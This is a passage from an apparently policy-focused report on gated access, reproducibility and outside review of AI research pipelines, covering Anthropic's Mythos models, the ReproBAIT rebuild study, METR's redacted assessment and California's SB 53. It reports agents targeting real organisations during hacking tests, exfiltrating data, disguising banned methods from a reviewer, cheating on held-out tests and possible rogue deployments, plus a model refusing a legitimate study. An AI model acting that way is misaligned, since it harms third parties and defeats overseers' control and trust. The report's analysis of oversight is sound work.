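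It is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the model itself. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) and colleagues at Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws. They found its advantage at discovering flaws unclear, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. The Firefox comparison has a similar weakness, since Anthropic doesn't give the cost of either search. The UK AI Security Institute found in tests that the model could exploit poorly defended systems, but had yet to try it against networks with active monitoring and real-time defence.

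A seven-month lead in April suggests that other developers would catch up around November. Anthropic itself forecast in June that many would do so within 6 to 12 months. On either estimate, gating could delay wide access to such abilities only by months.

Anthropic partly opened access much sooner. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. A week earlier, it had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had sufficiently robust safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, and acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

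That statement was a response to a US government order issued three days after the release. Anthropic had been told to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and it complied by disabling Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Access had returned by August, when ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that more defenders would get access.

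A research group whose pipeline relied on either model would have had to stop mid-experiment. This is a serious weakness in using gated access to make research reproducible. A developer could reduce it by publishing enough detail for others to repeat the main result with a different agent.

The early partners had also accepted confidentiality terms. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic loosened those terms in May so partners could publish what they found. Outside researchers with access to an alignment pipeline would need the same freedom, or the public would learn only the findings the developer chose to share.

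Anthropic published a hash of the details of unpatched flaws, which will let anyone confirm later that it had the information in April. An alignment developer that withholds transcripts or a held-out test could likewise publish hashes of them on the day it announces a result. The hashes wouldn't show that the withheld material is any good, but a reviewer who saw the material a year later could use them to check whether the developer had changed it.

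### A harness behind the gate

In May, Anthropic began offering the tools that its Glasswing partners had used, but only to qualifying security teams that request them. The tools include a harness that maps a codebase, starts several scanning agents, sorts their findings and writes reports. Three months later, Anthropic put its alignment harness online for anyone. The difference in access is defensible, because an attacker could use a flaw-finding harness immediately, but Anthropic has not given its reasons.

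The networking company Cisco, one of the Glasswing partners, took a third approach by publishing a specification of its own system so that other defenders could build something similar. A specification helps defenders only if they can turn it into working software, and attackers may be able to do the same.

### What ReproBAIT tested

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, measured how well coding agents can rebuild AI tools from published descriptions. The study, by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used three tools from biology and chemistry:

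- ProteinMPNN takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Its code and weights are public.
- RFdiffusion3 designs protein structures, and its code and weights are also public. The study tested only whether the rebuilt tool could generate backbones from scratch, not whether it could design proteins to fit other molecules.
- A closed-source tool, which the study does not name for commercial reasons, designs drug-like molecules. Its developers published a paper but no code or weights.

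Each agent had training data, software for measuring its progress, one graphics chip and 12 hours, but no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper and could build the tool by any method. Four agents made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full text, for a total of 72 attempts. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

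A separate system, which held the test data, then scored the finished tool:

reproduction fidelity = (rebuilt tool's score / original tool's score) × 100%

For ProteinMPNN, the score is the share of amino acids that match those in the natural protein. The original matches 50.9%, so the best rebuilt version, at 112.5% fidelity, matched about 57%. For the molecule tool, the score is the share of outputs that are chemically valid. For RFdiffusion3, it is the share of backbones that pass a consistency check, in which one program proposes a sequence for the backbone, another predicts how that sequence would fold, and the predicted shape must closely match the original.

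The table gives the average fidelity over three attempts, first with the abstract alone and then with the full paper.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Closed-source molecule tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% / 109.5% | 101.6% / 100.7% | 19.6% / 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% / 90.5% | 100.8% / 99.5% | 101.1% / 99.6% (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% / 92.0% | 100.7% / 99.2% | 0% / 0% |
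| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% / 76.7% | 100.5% / 99.9% | 2.1% / 18.2% |

All four agents matched the closed-source tool, but the test was easy. The tool's published score was 97.5%, so even a perfect score would give a fidelity of only 102.6%. A valid molecule is also not necessarily a useful drug, and the agents rebuilt only the basic generator, without the parts of the product that optimise its designs.

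No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, with near-perfect results, but it did so by looking up known proteins, and between 86% and 98% of its backbones were almost identical to existing ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its best attempt, but its backbones almost never contained sheets, a common structural element that appeared in 98 of 100 backbones from the original tool. The time limit may explain some of the failures, since the original training code scored zero under the same limit.

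The original ProteinMPNN code reached 89% in 12 hours on the same type of chip. Claude Opus 5 did better with only the abstract, so withholding the code would not have held it back. However, the model may have remembered some of the published code. An AI judge found signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts and in 3 of the 24 attempts for the closed-source tool.

Having the full paper raised the average score for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made no useful difference for the molecule tool, where scores were already near the maximum. The RFdiffusion3 scores varied too much to tell whether the paper helped. An attempt cost about $21 on average, so someone who wanted a copy could afford many attempts and keep the best.

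Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on keeping a tool's code private to control who gets its abilities. They consider the right response unclear but suggest exploring restrictions on data. Their agents were given the training data, so the study can't show how much harder the task would have been without it.

### GovAI on data and safeguards

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, written by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes a related argument using Evo 2, an open model of genomes. Evo 2's developers had kept viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data as a safeguard. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to retrain the model on viruses that infect humans. This took one weekend and about $760, and the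 agent never refused.

The retrained model clearly got better at predicting the viruses it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The experiment is therefore better evidence that retraining has become easy than that retraining restored the missing ability. Righetti and colleagues think the retrained model adds little risk, because other public models already perform better.

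Black had earlier done similar work over several weeks and withheld the dataset. Claude Code put together a similar one from public records, so keeping a dataset private may achieve little if its contents are public elsewhere. But Lukosiute also had training code that other researchers had published since Black's experiment, which probably saved her a good deal of time. Withholding that code might have delayed the retraining, even if it would not have prevented it.

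Righetti and colleagues recommend identity checks for users of powerful biological models and tighter control of new datasets that could help someone cause harm. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the data it relied on cost about $12 billion to produce. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds that leaving dangerous data out of pretraining works as a safeguard, but that further training may undo it.

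### Could an agent rebuild an alignment harness?

Nobody appears to have tested whether withheld code of this kind can be rebuilt from a published paper, so any answer is an inference from other kinds of software. A coding agent could probably rebuild most of Anthropic's August harness from the paper, which describes the loop, the scoring rule, the approval checks and the public tests. This would require writing ordinary software, not training a new model. If an agent could rebuild the harness this way, withholding only the code would have protected little.

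Two other studies also suggest that withheld code can be rebuilt. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) ran a coding agent 12 times on four papers. It matched all 158 of the results it set out to replicate, though numerical accuracy varied between runs. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had some success with agents that redid social-science analyses from a description of the methods and the original data, without seeing the code.

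The comparison is weakest on quality control. The ReproBAIT agents could score how well their tools worked and keep improving them, but a harness has no such score. It could run smoothly while letting research agents open the held-out test file, and its builder might never notice. An agent would therefore probably find the search loop easier to rebuild than the protections against cheating. This is a reason to publish the protections even if the developer withholds everything else, because safety researchers need results they can trust.

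ReproBAIT also offers limited evidence that the harness makes little difference for the strongest agents, which fits the evidence from Faraday. In single three-hour runs on the ProteinMPNN task, switching from a simple harness to the companies' own coding harnesses changed the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by at most 1.6 percentage points. Kimi K3's score with the full paper fell from 71.9% to zero, probably because it had trouble calling the new harness's tools.

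Other parts of a pipeline are much harder to recreate:

- **Model weights:** no paper lets an outsider cheaply reproduce a frontier model. But keeping the weights private doesn't stop anyone from using the model if the company sells access to it.
- **Computing power:** each of Anthropic's two largest August runs on open models used about 16,000 chip-hours, and knowing how to write the software doesn't supply the chips.
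- **Private tests:** an outsider can write new tests for the same fault but can't train a model to pass questions that nobody outside has seen.

A developer that wants to limit misuse should therefore focus more on who can use its agent, and for what, than on who can read its harness code. A user it turns away could still connect a rebuilt harness to an open model, which would probably be less capable but would have no identity check or logs.

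### Containment as a condition of access

In 2026 several organisations found that AI agents under test had acted outside their remit. For example, agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Automated research pipelines give agents similar opportunities. The August agents, for example, could search the web, and they wrote and ran code for up to 48 hours.

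AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A small group that leaves a downloaded harness running overnight might not notice until morning, if at all. A developer deciding whom to admit should therefore ask whether applicants can contain an agent, as well as whether they mean well. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme partly does this by requiring applicants for its two higher tiers to confirm that they control outgoing network traffic, which limits where an agent can send data.

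AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Before resuming most of its testing, it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A developer could set similar conditions for its pipeline and also require that someone always be available to stop a run.

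Cutting off the internet might not reduce research quality much, since the August agents did at least as well with a ready-made literature survey, though only in a single run.

A developer that hosts the pipeline can enforce these conditions itself. If it gives approved users a copy, it has to rely on their promises or on inspections. With an open release it can't set any conditions, but it can make an isolated container the default, so users must deliberately change the settings to give an agent more freedom.

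## METR's review of Anthropic and the redacted evidence

A company can also keep its automated research private and let an outsider inspect it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The review covered AI research at Anthropic in general, including capability work and engineering, so its scope was much wider than an alignment pipeline. It is still a good guide to what the public learns when a reviewer sees the evidence but readers see little of it.

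### What METR saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

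METR worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's test scores for them.

Those scores were still valuable, as were the dates when most employees got access to each model. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The unreleased models make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible. With only the public models, as Mowshowitz points out, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

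METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer that Anthropic made during earlier talks, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to remove. It cannot do this work without that access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether it gets access in future.

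Midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. This may be the most important gap in the assessment for anyone interested in alignment research, because a company could double its research speed while its safety teams gained very little.

### How fast, and how sure

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

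The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. A speed-up of 1.9 would mean, for example, that a score that had been rising by 10 points a year was now rising by 19.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
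| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the second row is a better guide to how much we can conclude from the benchmarks.

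METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. The newest models are close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

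AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. METR considers the link between these scores and broader real-world ability uncertain, and the Anthropic pipelines described earlier also performed best where a program could grade the result.

METR's overall range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the range from the public benchmark analyses. The two are not strictly comparable, since METR's range is a judgement and the benchmark range is a spread of calculated results. But the private evidence evidently did not enable a precise estimate of the speed-up. That evidence probably mattered more to METR's conclusions about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue, and readers have much less material for checking those conclusions.

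### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, then on a simple reading AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and other changes 0.2. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

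Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji and estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

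An outside critic, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the amount of labour and the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, progress would rise by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI labour alone explains 46% of the increase. METR's finding about training compute isn't enough to determine how much R&D compute contributed, because R&D compute is also used for the experiments that lead up to a model.

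Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit for the increase. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given it more ideas to test, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase. The distinction matters more for policy, and Tadepalli says the result favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

The formula also helps explain why the Slack polls are such weak evidence. With the same compute, twelve times as much labour would make progress almost four times as fast (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), about double METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimated how much faster they worked, or their speedup on their own tasks did not multiply the whole company's research labour by 12.

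People still direct most of the important work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers would especially want to check that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks.

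### What Anthropic could remove

The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, and it disclosed both. According to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions, although METR could state those conclusions freely.

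A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers get the benchmark analysis, the staff polls and some of what researchers said in interviews, but no separate figures for the stages of model training and no forecasts for future models.

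Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is the spillover argument applied to evidence about research instead of to software. It is plausible for bottlenecks, because a competitor that knew what holds Anthropic back could better decide where to spend its money. It is weaker for a single estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, which would reveal that better methods exist but not how they work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold both. White (2026) called the material "highly commercially sensitive" as well as useful to other developers in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Nobody can tell which reason explains each redaction without seeing the redacted material.

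METR has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms:

| METR publication | What METR used | What Anthropic could do | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026 | Tests of internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private company information | Redact its non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted |
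| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication | Nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), gave Anthropic the most power and ended with no redactions. But it was a lightweight review of one document, so it probably contained much less that Anthropic would want to remove. A reviewer who sees more secrets will usually have more to leave out, so the number of redactions alone is weak evidence of how open a company has been.

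METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

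That statement is more reassuring than the one in November, but readers still did not see everything. METR admits that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It did not mention these redactions individually because it judged them less important. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to maintain good relations with the companies.

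Companies also had the right to withdraw silently, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked the findings. A redaction statement can alert readers to missing evidence only if the report is published. A developer that invites reviewers to inspect an alignment pipeline could avoid this problem by announcing the review before it begins.

### Two versions of the August risk report

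METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its production software, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

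The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but it would also have fit 1.2, and readers had no way to know which was closer to the real figure. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thought from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its amended filing to go public, dated 10 November, Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

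In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could hardly have reached the second conclusion with confidence.

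METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

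The February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey without publishing them in full. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. Its approval of a conclusion should therefore not be taken as approval of the decision to withhold the supporting evidence.

### What the reviewer's word is worth

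These comparisons are the best evidence that outside review is useful. METR caught a misleading summary and a counting error, and it put unreleased models on a timeline that outsiders could not have built. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. A reader who trusts METR can be fairly confident that Anthropic did not invent the acceleration or choose one flattering benchmark to show it.

The review helps readers much less with questions of interpretation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them. A trusted reviewer could check Anthropic's claim against a single clear number, but another competent team might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and METR's own team was not unanimous. Reviewers can also have the same mistaken assumptions as the company, a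 risk the UK AI Security Institute warns about in alignment research.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that auditing works best when people agree on what to measure and how, and that research on losing control of AI has no such agreed methods. Cotra objects that if reviewers publish only their judgements, other researchers can't criticise the methods or develop better standards, even if every judgement so far has been right.

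In the letter to Parliament, White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make them hard for others to verify. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report. The committee's chair replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne wrote that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent confidential disclosure, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

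Byrne is right to distinguish between giving the evidence to a competitor and giving it to a parliamentary committee. The risks are very different, although a committee can leak too. A second technical team would probably be better than a committee at checking METR's reasoning. The team could make its own estimate from the same material before seeing METR's, then publish only the two estimates and, as far as Anthropic allowed, the reasons for any difference.

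An alignment pipeline would be easier to review than a whole company's research speed. A reviewer could rerun a discovered method on the held-out test, plant known cheats to see how many the monitor catches, or check how Anthropic calculated the efficiency of its Opus 4.8 repair. The reviewer could publish the result of each check without releasing the harness or transcripts. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer to report honestly, but they would rely much less on its judgement.

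### Measures that companies could report

METR spent eleven weeks assembling evidence that companies could collect routinely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. It emphasizes the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

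Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way few human researchers would accept. But agents also produce more work to check, and people who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect or receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests and staff surveys, split by type of work | Whether AI helps safety research as much as capability research | Companies |
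| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much authority people have handed over | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Retrospective checks of oversight | How many AI errors human reviewers missed | Companies, with considerable effort |
| AI subversion incidents | How often agents work around their controls | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| Distribution of compute | Which activities use the most computing power | Companies and governments, with outside estimates from public sources |
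| Capital share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from researchers to machines | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |

No single measure is enough, and Chan and colleagues stress that the measures work best together. More AI involvement in important decisions might be harmless if reviewers rarely find errors afterwards, but the company has a more serious problem if AI involvement and the errors reviewers find are both rising.

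Some of these figures would have helped with disputes in METR's assessment. A breakdown of compute over time could test Tadepalli's argument. It could also replace the check that Anthropic dropped, if it separated safety from capabilities. The August harness paper already reports one such figure, the number of confirmed cases of cheating. A developer could report that number for every pipeline, along with the monitor's success rate on planted cheats, and reveal almost nothing that would help a competitor.

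Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, and that these perhaps be published as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets and show the general trend, but they would hide a company that was moving much faster or more carelessly than the rest, which is the one a regulator would most need to know about.

### What the law requires

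California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

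SB 53 covers an automated research pipeline only as an internal use of a frontier model. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring counts as a reportable incident only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe. The August agents disguised banned training methods to get them past a reviewer, but this would almost certainly not meet that standard. The law does not require a company to report how much AI speeds up its research or to publish a harness.

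SB 53 sets a useful rule for redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents the law requires it to publish, but it must keep the originals for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. This doesn't cover METR's assessment, which was voluntary. Extending the rule to voluntary reviews would at least ensure that a later investigator could find the missing evidence.

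The 2025 safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they identify systemic risks. Companies that sign the code report on their models to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The code is voluntary, and the legal duties behind it apply mainly to models on the EU market. It could therefore cover the commercial model that runs a research agent, but it might not cover a pipeline built on a model that never leaves the company.

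Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves the company to negotiate what the evaluator sees and what the public reads. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would take that choice away from the company.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further than disclosure. White says that Amodei's principles for safety legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. A regulator would have to measure the speed to enforce the limit. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, so a company could dispute almost any finding that it had broken the limit. The regulator would also need the evidence that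 Anthropic has so far kept from Parliament.
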